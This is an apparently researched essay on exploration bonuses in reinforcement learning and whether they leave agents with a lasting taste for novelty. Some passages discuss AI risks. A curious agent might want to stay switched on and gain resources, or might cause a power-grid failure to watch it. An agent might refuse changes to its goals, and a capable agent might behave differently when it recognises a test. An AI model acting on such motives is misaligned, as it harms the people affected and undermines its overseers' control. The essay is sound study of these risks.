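Sometimes an ordinary bonus doesn't change which policies are best, whatever its weight. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this "bonus redundancy" for a memory task in which the agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and must then repeat them in reverse. The first mistake ends the episode. Their result covers any bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far.

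The proof works because the agent can't choose what it sees. Its actions affect only how long the episode lasts, and each correct symbol extends it. A longer episode can only add to the bonus and requires more correct answers, so the best way to collect the bonus is to do the task perfectly. If the task reward arrives only at the end of the episode, γ must also exceed 0.9. Otherwise, the agent might do better to fail early and collect partial credit sooner.

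The setting is very narrow because there is nothing to explore. The result holds exactly for E3B but only approximately for NovelD, because NovelD scores the observation that follows an action. In the paper's experiments, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 8 percentage points, and NovelD's bonus was zero throughout. The proposition is therefore little reassurance about tasks in which the agent can choose between the goal and something new.

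### Annealing and the bonuses it leaves behind

If the bonus conflicts with the task, the designer can still remove it before training ends. One method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), starts with the full bonus and lowers its weight by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches zero. After that, only the task reward counts, and the agent needs enough remaining training time to learn the best policy.

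The Atari results give annealing some support. Chen and colleagues found that RND with a decaying weight outperformed RND with a fixed one. In the games where RND beat task reward alone, the two versions had almost identical average scores, though with very wide confidence intervals. There was no clear sign that the decay reduced the benefit of exploring. However, Forbes and colleagues found that PIES didn't beat plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. They point out that agents in this game need the bonus during training to earn task reward consistently.

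The bonus also continues to influence the agent for a time after it is removed. Many agents choose actions by their estimated future reward, and these estimates include bonuses from earlier in training. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, warn that changing the bonus weight affects only future rewards. An agent with outdated estimates tends to explore too much and may get stuck moving between neighbouring states.

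Suppose an agent has been earning a bonus of 1 per step by staying in a room. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it has learned that staying is worth 100. The designer then sets the bonus weight to zero. At each step, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward is now zero, but the next state is the same room, which the agent still values at 100. The target is therefore 99, and the first update lowers the estimate only to 99.9.

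The estimate falls by 0.1 per cent per step, so it takes about 2,300 steps to drop to 10. If the agent could earn a task reward worth 5 elsewhere, it would stay in the room for about 3,000 steps after the bonus had disappeared. If the agent leaves and doesn't return, the outdated estimate can remain indefinitely. A bonus that fades through learning can cause the same lag.

Morere and Ramos propose keeping separate estimates of future task reward, Q, and future bonus, U. The agent then chooses actions by

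Q + κU

where κ sets the influence of exploration. Setting κ to zero removes the old bonuses from the agent's decisions at once. The agent still needs good estimates of future task reward, and it may not have them if exploration has taken it mostly to places that are useless for the task.

### Who sets the schedule?

A designer who anneals the bonus has to decide when the agent no longer needs it. This decision is hardest when the task reward is sparse, because nobody knows in advance how long the agent will take to find the reward.

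Suppose an exploring agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the reward in each episode, and no chance once the bonus is gone. If the designer removes the bonus after 1,000 episodes, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of never finding the reward. Lowering this risk to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 episodes. But if the true chance per episode is 1 in 10,000, 4,600 episodes leave a 63 per cent chance of failure. Reducing the bonus gradually could make these risks worse, because the agent would explore less as the bonus's weight fell.

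The designer could instead wait until the agent starts earning task reward before reducing the bonus. EIPO automates a similar decision but, like Agent57's controller, relies on differences in task reward. If neither of EIPO's policies earns task reward, its update rule provides no basis for changing α, and the bonus keeps its current influence. Waiting for success can therefore keep the bonus on indefinitely in tasks where the agent is failing.

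Giving the bonus a smaller weight doesn't help either while it is the agent's only reward. A potential-based bonus avoids the problem because its total is the same for every policy. But an agent that fully understood such a bonus would then have no reason to search for the task reward rather than stand still.

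## Search heuristic or final goal

Setting the bonus weight to zero changes the agent's later rewards, but it doesn't show whether the agent has already come to value novelty for its own sake. Sceptics think this is unlikely, because a capable agent can work out when new information is worth having and so doesn't need a taste for novelty. Training can still give the agent that taste, even if they are probably right that it doesn't need one.

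### A test for a final goal

An agent has novelty as a final goal if it would keep seeking novelty even when it knew the information would serve no other purpose. Someone who reads a manual only to repair a boiler will stop if the boiler starts working again, but an enthusiast will keep reading.

People use the word "curiosity" for both a search heuristic and a final goal, which causes a lot of confusion. The forum post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates the behaviour that helps a mind understand the world, the drive that evolution gave humans to produce that behaviour, and the value people place on discovery for its own sake. An AI with difficult aims probably needs the behaviour. For example, it has to notice when something surprises it and keep looking until it has an explanation. That doesn't mean the AI will value discovery for its own sake.

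The post makes the same point about survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee has to avoid trucks, but it can do so without fearing death, by working out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed.

Sceptics argue that exploring helps with almost any goal, and that a capable agent can calculate how much a given piece of information would help. Such an agent can explore as much as its goals require without liking novelty at all. Sceptics conclude that an exploration bonus won't leave the agent with a liking for novelty, but this last step needs separate support.

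The fullest version of the argument, without its last step, is in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. It was written to counter the hope that a very capable AI would inevitably share human tastes and so bring about a future people would like.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the improvement an agent can expect in its later decisions from learning something:

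value of information = expected payoff if the agent learns the answer before choosing − expected payoff if it chooses now

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 5. Lever B gives either 8 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. It should pull A, since B gives 4 on average. If it knew what B gives, it would pull B in the first case and A in the second, for an average of 6.5. The information therefore adds 1.5 on average to every pull the agent has left.

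If nobody tells the agent B's payoff, it has to pull B to find out. Pulling B yields 1 less than pulling A on average, but what the agent learns raises its expected payoff by 1.5 on each later pull. With ten pulls left, trying B gains 12.5 overall, and with two left it gains 0.5. On the final pull it loses 1, because the agent has no later decision to improve.

The final pull is therefore a simple case of the test for a final goal. An agent that cares only about the payoff pulls A, while one that also values trying something new at more than 1 pulls B, even though it knows it can never use what it learns.

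The value of information also differs from every exploration bonus described so far. If B in the example paid either 4 or 0 instead, the agent would be as uncertain as before, and a single pull of B would still yield one bit of information. But A would be the better lever either way, so that information would have no value. An information-gain bonus would be the same in both versions, and so would a count-based bonus for the first pull.

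An obvious objection is that people often benefit from investigating things with no apparent use. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an odd patch of dirt that hides buried treasure. A calculation based on a list of specific answers and their benefits might assign the patch no value, while a curious person would dig anyway. The reply is that human curiosity is already selective. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. A mind that doesn't feel curiosity could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating.

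For instance, if one oddity in 500 has led to something worth 1,000, investigating the next one is worth 2 on average. The agent should investigate whenever it gives up less than that by doing so. It can then refine separate estimates for squawks and patches of ground. Such an agent would investigate things for no specific reason, and an observer could easily mistake it for a curious one.

This is a good argument about what is possible, but a weaker description of agents that anyone could build, because the exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The agent has to consider how each possible answer would change the next question it asks. With two possible answers to each question, 50 questions in a row have about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of answers. A real agent must use shortcuts, and a good one is "try what you haven't tried", which is roughly what a count-based bonus teaches. An agent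 that uses this shortcut as a tool would drop it on the final pull, while an agent that follows it as a fixed habit might not.

### Cheesecake and the length of the search

An agent that explores only to serve another goal stops when exploring is no longer worthwhile. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years and use up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this unbearably boring, but it wouldn't care.

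The example is deliberately simplified, but it shows how an agent could explore on an enormous scale without valuing novelty. It also suggests that exploration takes up a tiny part of the agent's existence, here one galaxy in a billion, though that share depends on how good the undiscovered options might be.

Suppose an agent will eat a million cheesecakes and rates each recipe between 0 and 1, with every rating equally likely. If the best so far rates m, trying a new recipe improves on it by (1 − m)²/2 on average, counting failures as no improvement, and the agent gains that amount at every later meal. On the trial itself, the agent gives up m − 1/2 on average, the difference between its favourite and an average cake. With a million meals left, the total expected gain exceeds this loss until m reaches about 0.999. Reaching that rating takes about 1,000 trials, so the agent explores for about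 0.1 per cent of its life.

The answer is very different if quality has no upper limit. The table shows the share of meals in which the agent tries a new recipe, assuming it knows how quality varies and doesn't discount the future.

| How quality varies | A million meals | A trillion meals |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| No limit; the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) | about 8% | about 4% |
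| No limit; the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for x above 1 | about 40% | about 40% |

In the last case, outstanding recipes are rare but so much better than the rest that the agent keeps looking for them for much of its life, and only because it wants to eat well.

Some experiments are also slow. An agent looking for the best way to settle the Milky Way can't finish a full-scale trial in less than about 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross it. Critics of the cheesecake picture have made this objection, and it seems right. An agent with no taste for novelty may still explore for a very long time if its goal involves a large, unfamiliar world.

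Long exploration is therefore poor evidence that an agent values novelty for its own sake. But instrumental exploration doesn't necessarily end soon, and an agent's disruptive experiments may be just as disruptive when they serve some other goal.

### Would an agent adopt curiosity, or give it up?

A capable agent could perhaps rewrite its own goals. If it started without a taste for novelty, would it add one?

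If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI without curiosity wouldn't choose to add it as a final goal, because an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it came to value happiness, it would be glad of the change and never want to reverse it. But it would also spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it declines the change. Similarly, if the AI already investigates whatever is worth investigating, taking delight in discovery adds nothing that it wants. The supplement compares this to taking a drug that makes people love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't improve their shopping trips, and it might leave them opening and closing the door without getting in.

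The supplement also argues that an AI that begins with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. An agent with limited resources has a reason to stop spending them on useless puzzles, whatever its other goals. This would support the sceptics, because greater capability would then remove any lasting curiosity the bonus had produced.

However, the argument about titanium cubes counts against this if curiosity is already a final goal. Suppose an agent values each cube at 1 and each discovery at 2, and expects to produce 80 cubes and 20 discoveries, for a score of 120. If it deleted its liking for discovery, it would make 100 cubes instead, which scores only 100 by its present values. It would therefore keep its liking for discovery, for the same reason that an agent that values only cubes would refuse to start valuing happiness.

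A capable agent has reason to drop curiosity if it is only an inefficient tool, and to protect it if it is one of the agent's goals. The supplement allows for this, since it applies the pressure towards efficiency only to agents that have no separate preference for their current way of seeking information. It also distinguishes the impulse to investigate from whatever makes people enjoy and approve of that impulse. An agent trained with a bonus might acquire only the impulse. It could then regard its curiosity much as a person regards nail-biting, and get rid of it when it had the chance.

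Nobody knows whether an exploration bonus would produce a search heuristic, a final goal, or neither. Greater capability might remove a preference for novelty or entrench it.

### What evolution did with curiosity

Human curiosity shows that a mind can acquire a final goal it doesn't need. Curiosity probably evolved because knowledge is sometimes useful in ways an animal can't foresee. People now pursue knowledge for its own sake, including knowledge that will never help them survive or have children. If Anyone Builds It accepts this and concedes that something similar could happen in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots: "Maybe LLMs will get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values." ("Terminal values" are final goals.) A footnote adds that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

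In those passages, the supplement argues that a superintelligence would not need curiosity and would be unlikely to have the human kind. It leaves open the possibility most relevant here, that training could instil some kind of curiosity.

The human taste for novelty is very particular. According to a summary of a 2009 essay, reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, people don't want to become bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to become bored with playing one level of a video game over and over. Changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a different game to them. But some exploration bonuses treat a new pattern of pixels as novel. If training with such a bonus did leave a lasting taste, it might be for flickering screens or near misses with skulls, and bear little resemblance to a scientist's curiosity.

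There are two ways to compare evolution to training, and they support different conclusions. The first treats evolution as the training process and the human mind as the result. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and novelty mattered only as a means to those ends, yet humans came to value it for itself. On this reading, an AI could also come to value novelty for itself even if its reward contained no exploration bonus, as long as exploring often helped it earn task reward.

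We can also treat a single human life as the training process, with inborn curiosity as part of the reward. This is closer to an agent with an exploration bonus. But a designer can set the bonus weight to zero, whereas a person's inborn curiosity is never switched off. An adult who still enjoys discovery may still be receiving the reward, so human curiosity is weak evidence about what remains after a bonus is removed.

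### Conditions that AI systems may lack

Animals may also need curiosity for reasons that don't apply to software. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website that also appears as a comment on the forum post, argues that training produces abilities such as curiosity only when they help increase reward. According to the essay, this requires an environment unpredictable enough to be worth exploring, but not so unpredictable that nothing learned is useful later. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for learning to be worth the effort.

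Gwern gives the example of a kitten, which has to learn to hunt through play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body within seconds or minutes. A fleet of robots could also pool their experience and learn from recordings of humans, which already show many foolish actions.

A fleet can explore without any member behaving curiously. In posterior sampling, each robot picks a hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to that hypothesis's probability, and then acts as if it were true. In the original lever problem, each robot has an even chance of picking the hypothesis that B yields 8 and pulling B. Otherwise it pulls A. In a fleet of ten, the chance that no robot tries B is 1 in 1,024, so the fleet almost certainly learns whether B yields 8 in one round, even though each robot only pulled the lever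 that was better under its hypothesis.

Designers add exploration bonuses for tasks with sparse rewards, where random action can fail, as the early failures in Montezuma's Revenge show. The comment's claim that even random action works surprisingly well for agents trained this way is too optimistic for those tasks.

Gwern makes a good case that training on task reward alone need not produce a curiosity drive. The same reasoning is much less reassuring when the reward includes an exploration bonus. If training produces whatever increases reward, it would favor seeking novelty, which the bonus rewards directly. The conditions on the list no longer prevent this, because the agent gets the bonus for a new experience whether or not that experience is useful later.

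### Curiosity that developers build in

Another commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objects that the argument leaves out training. A superintelligence could use planning to decide when to explore, but developers first have to produce one. Early in training, the agent has a poor model of the world and can't estimate what information is worth. A curiosity reward lets it improve through free play in the meantime. The commenter therefore expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless developers make quite a big effort to avoid them.

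This guess seems reasonable for systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. Curiosity terms are simple to write and already help in some hard games, so a developer who found one useful would have little reason to leave it out. The guess applies less clearly to systems that learn mostly from human data.

Some designs would also use curiosity after training. In the architecture that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a component called the intrinsic cost represents what the agent tries to avoid. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* notes that his paper names hunger, pain and curiosity as likely parts of this component. The agent uses the intrinsic cost when it plans, so satisfying curiosity would be one of its goals whether or not training instilled it.

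The critique argues that these built-in drawbacks work against human control because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to share intermediate aims. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. A curious one would also want laboratories, computers and the freedom to run experiments. Its curiosity could also conflict directly with its task. If an agent running a power grid wondered how the grid would fail under an unusual load, and valued the answer for its own sake, it would have a reason to cause the failure and observe it.

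Removing the curiosity term may change a planning agent's behaviour at once, but it has no such immediate effect on an agent that acts through a trained policy.

### The suggestion that curiosity could fade out

If an agent needs a bonus early but can calculate the value of information later, an obvious plan is to let its curiosity fade once instrumental reasoning can replace it. AI-safety researchers have suggested this in forum discussions, usually tentatively. The plan goes further than annealing because they hope the agent's own motivation will fade along with the bonus.

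The agent might lose the taste by rewriting itself, with the complications already described, or continued training on task reward might gradually remove it. But training can do that only in situations where the taste makes the agent get less reward.

The lever example shows how easily training can lack such situations. Suppose every training episode has 100 pulls, and one agent calculates the value of information while another also values trying a new lever at 2. Both agents pull B first, then keep pulling whichever lever gives more reward. They make the same choices and earn the same task reward in every episode, so training doesn't favour either one. The agents would differ only in an episode with a single pull, where the calculating agent would choose A and the novelty-seeking agent would choose B.

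Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something the designer didn't intend. Exploration is especially prone to this because a sensible agent explores early, when novelty and usefulness tend to coincide. By the time new information is no longer useful, the agent may have nothing new left to try. A preference for novelty could then survive any amount of further training in the same environment.

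Training in richer environments would help if some of them contained new things that were plainly useless and took effort to reach. A designer who wanted curiosity to fade out would have to include them deliberately.

### What happens when the bonus is switched off

The effect of removing a bonus depends on what happens to the policy afterwards. A frozen policy keeps whatever tendency to explore it had when training ended, unless it receives the current bonus as an input.

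If training continues on task reward alone, the preference for unfamiliar options can weaken, at a rate that depends on how much task reward it loses. Suppose a policy picks an unfamiliar door over a familiar one nine times out of ten, and the unfamiliar door now yields 0.1 less task reward. Policy-gradient training shifts probability towards actions that yield more reward than average. In a simple version with a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 2,700 updates on this choice before the policy picks the unfamiliar door only one time in ten, or about 27,000 if that door yields only 0.01 less. If both doors yield the same reward, the average update is zero and the preference stays where it was, unless the algorithm also pushes the policy towards more random choices, as many do, which would slowly bring the preference back to about even.

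A harmful taste for novelty should disappear faster than a harmless one, at least in the training environments, which supports the sceptics. But a taste that is harmless in a video game may be harmful elsewhere, and habits that do little harm in training are the most likely to survive it.

People who argue about AI goals often say that "reward is not the optimization target". They mean that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but the policy need not represent reward or try to obtain it. When an action leads to reward, training strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action.

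Sceptics can argue that an agent rewarded for novelty need not have novelty as a final goal. Pathak and colleagues' agent in Doom, for example, might learn to go through doors because they led to new rooms. This habit is narrow and would have little effect in a world without doors. Designers who fear that an agent will seek novelty in general may be assuming that it has learned to pursue the exact quantity its reward function measures.

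But the same observation undermines much of the reassurance from the bonus's size, because calculations about the best policy may not describe the trained one. When a bonus shrinks to zero, it stops reinforcing the habits it created but doesn't erase them. Even without a bonus, training may strengthen a general habit of trying new things, because trying new things often leads to task reward in a complicated environment.

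An agent's existing motives can also influence which new habits it acquires. Suppose it cares about honest work and foresees that experimenting with cheating would succeed and make it more inclined to cheat. It might avoid the experiment for that reason, just as someone can be curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. Its habit of trying new things would then exclude things that would corrupt it. This is a hopeful possibility, but it requires an agent with good values and considerable foresight, and it gives no protection early in training, when the bonus usually has the most influence.

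### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to directly test whether an exploration bonus leaves behind a final goal. Several of the studies already described come close, but each lacks something essential.

Parisi and colleagues froze policies trained without task reward and tested them in new environments. Exploring was useful there, so a policy could have explored out of habit, for its own sake or as a general strategy for finding goals. Never Give Up's zero-bonus policy plays Pong well, but it trained on task reward from the start, so its performance doesn't show what happens when a policy loses a bonus it used to receive.

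Chen and colleagues did reduce a bonus during training and found that their agents scored well. But they compared game scores, and a remaining preference for novelty needn't lower the score in a game where exploring does little to hinder play. Henaff and colleagues' result is more suggestive, because their agents passed up some of the episodic bonus once they began to earn task reward. Agents would be expected to do this if they had sought novelty only as a route to the goal, but also if they valued both and valued the task more, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

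A direct test would need agents that differed only in their training reward. One group would train on task reward alone. The other would start with an exploration bonus, lose it, and then train on task reward until both groups performed equally well. The researchers would then freeze both groups' policies and offer the agents something new and useless that they could reach only by giving up some task reward. The groups would also need to explore similarly well in ordinary tasks, because otherwise the comparison would measure exploration skill as well as preference for novelty.

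Researchers could score such a test by varying lever A's reward on a final pull and finding the point at which the agent stops choosing the untried lever, B. If B's average reward is 4 and the agent switches to A only when A's reward is above 6, it is giving up as much as 2 for novelty. A calculating agent switches at 4. An agent that picks B however large A's reward is probably has a fixed habit, since an agent weighing novelty against other goals should choose A once its reward is large enough. Researchers could also move the new thing behind an unfamiliar obstacle. An agent that finds another way to reach it is more likely to be pursuing novelty than repeating a movement.

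Researchers would have to repeat this test with several kinds of novelty, because an agent might ignore an untried lever and still go out of its way to see a new room. They could also vary how long the agents trained after the bonus was removed, to see whether the taste for novelty fades and how fast.

The hardest part is making sure the agent knows the information is useless. A game-playing agent learns such things mostly by trial and error. If researchers teach it that a certain kind of novelty never leads to reward, they also train it to avoid that novelty, which may remove the preference they hoped to detect. They could avoid this by teaching the agent to use a countdown clock in tasks that offer nothing new, and only later showing it something new with one step left. Even then, the agent might choose the new thing because it had failed to connect the clock with the value of learning.

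Researchers could explain the situation in words to a more capable agent, or rely on it to work out for itself that the information was useless. If it kept exploring, misunderstanding would then be a less likely reason. But such an agent might also recognise the set-up as a test and behave differently as a result.

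## Open worlds where new things keep appearing

Most of the evidence for fading comes from worlds with a fixed number of states, such as small grids and the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In a world with no practical end, the average bonus may not fade even if the bonus for each state does. Whether the average fades depends on how quickly the agent keeps finding new states.

### How fast the supply of new states must grow

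Let K(T) be the number of distinct states the agent has met by step T. The earlier limit of 2β√(KT) on the total count-based bonus still holds with K(T) in place of K, because it depends only on how the agent divided its steps among the states it actually met. Dividing by T gives

average bonus ≤ 2β√(K(T)/T)

There is also a lower limit. The first visit to each state gives a bonus of β, so the total is at least βK(T), and

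average bonus ≥ βK(T)/T

Both limits go to zero if K(T) grows more slowly than T. If K(T) grows in proportion to T, the lower limit stays above zero, and so does the average bonus.

Suppose β = 1 and K(T) is the square root of T. After 100 million steps, the agent has met 10,000 states and its average bonus is at most 0.02. After a trillion steps, it has met a million states and its average bonus is at most 0.002. The agent keeps meeting new states, but too rarely for them to affect the average much.

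Now suppose the agent enters a new state every ten steps, visits it ten times and moves on. The ten visits give a total bonus of 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√10, or about 5, so the agent averages about 0.5 per step. The bonus within each state falls from 1 to 0.32 over those visits, but the long-run average bonus never declines because the agent keeps entering new states.

K(T) depends on the agent's policy as well as on the world. In an endless corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random covers about 1.6√T distinct squares, or about 16,000 after 100 million steps. An agent that keeps walking in one direction reaches a new square at every step and collects the full β each time. Training on the bonus favours this second policy.

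This changes the comparison with the task reward. Suppose a task-focused policy earns 0.1 more task reward per step than an exploring policy, again with β = 1. If K(T) is √T, the task-focused policy is sure to be ahead in total after 160,000 steps. But if the exploring policy finds a new state every ten steps and collects 0.5 per step in bonuses, a task-focused policy that stays in familiar places never catches up. The designer can't rely on fading here and needs a small or annealed bonus weight. With β = 0.1, for example, the exploring policy's average bonus is only 0.05 per step, less than the 0.1 it gives up in task reward, so the task-focused policy comes out ahead.

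If the agent discounts the future, the distance to the next new state matters more than the lifetime average. If the agent reaches a new state every ten steps, the future first-visit bonuses are worth about 9.5β in total at γ = 0.99, however long it has been running. In the √T world, the typical gap between new states is about 2√T steps. After a million steps, the gap is about 2,000 steps, and discounting reduces a bonus that far away to almost nothing.

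### What counts as the same state

An agent in a room with 30 light switches flips one switch per step. If the state is the whole pattern of lights, there are about a billion states. By flipping the switches in the right order, the agent can see a new pattern at every step for a million steps and collect an average bonus of β. If the state is only the last switch flipped and its new position, there are 60 states, and the same behaviour in the same room earns an average bonus of at most 0.016β over those million steps.

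Neither description suits every purpose. Counting whole patterns rewards the agent for fiddling with the lights, but counting single switches would not encourage it to find the one combination that opens a safe.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, distinguish "semantic" novelty from the "combinatorial" novelty of random arrangements. They built small grid worlds in which walls or balls appeared in random places, so an agent could keep seeing new layouts without meeting any new kind of thing. They also compared two ways of defining a state. One agent used hand-made states, which recorded its position and the direction it faced. The other, built on a system called Dreamer, learned its own compact description of the screen as it explored. A learned description can change during training, so visits counted under an old description may not carry over to the new one,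 and a familiar place can then look new.

The growth condition also applies only to bonuses that fall as β/√n. Mantiuk and colleagues used a different bonus, the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits. If an agent divides its time equally among 100 states, this bonus settles at about 4.6. With 10,000 states, it settles at about 9.2. A growing world therefore makes this bonus larger, even if new states appear more and more rarely.

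### Does generalisation use up the novelty?

A sceptic can reply that capable agents generalise. Someone who has seen a thousand kitchens finds little to learn in the next one, even though its arrangement of cups is new. If the bonus comes from a learned predictor or a pseudo-count, experience in one kitchen lowers the bonus in others. The number of states that seem new may then grow much more slowly than the number of distinct states. This reply is strong for worlds built from a limited set of parts, and it gets stronger as the predictor improves.

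However, for the bonus to fade, the component that computes it has to generalise. A policy might handle unfamiliar kitchens perfectly while a weak predictor still makes large errors in them, and the bonus would then stay large. Random network distillation also depends on its predictor not generalising too far.

The agent can also look for exceptions. Suppose generalisation cuts the bonus to 0.01 in 99 per cent of new scenes but leaves it at 1 in the rest. An agent that meets scenes at random collects about 0.02 per step. If it learns to recognise the exceptions from a distance and reaches one every ten steps, it collects about 0.11. Better generalisation lowers the bonus in ordinary scenes, but it may also help the agent predict where the exceptions are.

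### Discovery slows in many human records

The sceptic's other reply is that discovery usually slows down. A reader meets many new words on the first page of a novel and far fewer on the last. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words grows roughly as N^b, where N is the number of words read and b is below 1. The rate of discovery then falls as N^(b−1), and K(T) grows more slowly than T, which is the condition under which the average count-based bonus vanishes.

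Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found the same pattern in texts from Project Gutenberg, songs and artists on the music site Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia, and tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. The table uses their exponents to estimate how much longer an agent would need to run for its average bonus to fall tenfold. One column is for an agent whose visits are assumed to be as uneven as those in the human records, and the other is for an agent that visits every state it has found equally often.

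| What counts as new | Exponent b | Uneven visits, as in the record | Equal visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed world) | 0 | 100 times | 100 times |
| A word | 0.45 | 100 times | 4,300 times |
| An artist | 0.56 | 190 times | 35,000 times |
| A song | 0.68 | 1,300 times | 1.8 million times |
| A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 22,000 times | 500 million times |
| A tag | 0.78 | 35,000 times | 1.2 billion times |

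These estimates are rough because they assume each power law continues far beyond the data. The two columns differ because people keep going back to their favourites. An agent that did the same would spend most of its steps in states where the bonus had worn off. An agent that maximised the bonus would avoid those states and spread its visits more evenly, so its average bonus would fall much more slowly.

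The Last.fm exponent also depends on what counts as the same thing. The same listening histories give 0.68 for songs and 0.56 for artists.

The data supports the sceptics in one respect, since every exponent is below 1. But nobody was rewarding the people who produced it for novelty as they wrote, listened and edited. Some of the records also pool many people's activity. For example, a newcomer's first edit of an old Wikipedia page counts as new, so the growth in those records doesn't measure how fast any one person discovers things.

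Choosing differently could change the exponent as well as the spread of visits. Tria and colleagues explain the slowdown with an urn of coloured balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a different new colour. The extra copies represent habit, and the new colours represent what the biologist Stuart Kauffman called the adjacent possible, the things one step away from what already exists. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes the boundaries of the adjacent possible as growing while one explores them, much as each new room in a house may have more doors.

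When ρ is larger than ν, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows as N^(ν/ρ). With ρ = 8 and ν = 5, the exponent is 0.625, and new colours become rarer over time. When ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws. With ρ = 4 and ν = 5, one draw in six continues to produce a new colour indefinitely.

An exploration bonus works against habit, so it should act like a lower ρ. It could keep discovery steady where it would otherwise slow, without any change in what there is to discover.

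A preference for related things also slows discovery. In an extended version of the model, balls unrelated to the last one drawn get a lower weight, η, in the next draw. With ρ = 8, ν = 10 and η = 0.3, Tria and colleagues give an exponent of 0.375. With η = 1, which removes the preference, new items would make up about 18 per cent of draws indefinitely. A person who spends a month on one composer shows this preference, whereas an agent that wanted only novelty would have no reason to stay on the subject.

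The urn model favors the opposing view in one way, because it assumes that a late discovery opens up as many possibilities as an early one. If later discoveries open up fewer, the growth of K(T) can slow even for an agent with no habits. Discoveries may also take longer. Slow experiments, such as a trial settlement of the Milky Way, would make exploration last a very long time while keeping the average bonus low.

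### When the world is too big to remember

An agent with limited memory can forget states it has visited and find them new again, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a visited state stays visited. Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed the big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises as the view that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to simulate fully. Faster computers may not help, because they also let people deploy more complex agents, which become part of the world to be simulated. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an agent inside its world would have to model itself in every detail, which would require a self-model as big as the whole agent.

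An agent in this position must decide what to keep. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes how the agent has to discard information to take in more, and how the world appears to the agent to keep changing even if the world's rules are fixed.

An agent with a short memory can collect first-visit bonuses forever in a small, fixed world, just as it could in an endless one. If it walks around a ring of 1,000 rooms and its bonus depends on a memory of the last 100, it has forgotten each room by the time it returns, so it collects a first-visit bonus of β at every step. With exact counts, the average bonus per step over a million steps would be about 0.06β.

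A memory that could hold 1,000 rooms would end this, so greater capability supports the sceptic's case in the ring example. It doesn't help if the world is bigger than any memory the agent could have. If the rooms follow a simple pattern, the agent could also compress what it knows into one rule that covers them all, leaving little to forget.

The designer can also compute the bonus from a memory separate from the agent's own. A large table of visit counts takes little storage and keeps old counts, though it still needs a good definition of a state.

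*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the hypothesis by treating the agent as a computation running inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A large enough pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so in principle an agent could be a pattern that occupies a finite part of the grid.

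They then define a quantity called interactivity, which measures how much the agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future given the past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, whereas earlier it was the number of states. A thousand random coin flips score about zero because the past doesn't help to predict them, and so do a thousand zeros, because they are already simple.

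This K can't be computed in general, so the practical version uses prediction errors. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's reward is the frozen copy's total squared error over some period minus the learning copy's. Pure noise gives roughly no reward because both copies predict it about equally badly, and anything the frozen copy already predicts well also gives none.

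Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the practical version has limited capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result is partly built into the definition, since the two copies are identical once learning stops, which makes the reward zero. Under the original formula, an agent could keep interactivity high without any new learning by memorising a random string of 1,000 bits and repeating it for ever. Each repetition would be complex on its own and easy to predict from the past.

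In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. A deep linear network did this by generating a wave that slowly changed shape, and larger networks sustained higher interactivity. A standard nonlinear network, the kind most deep-learning systems use, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

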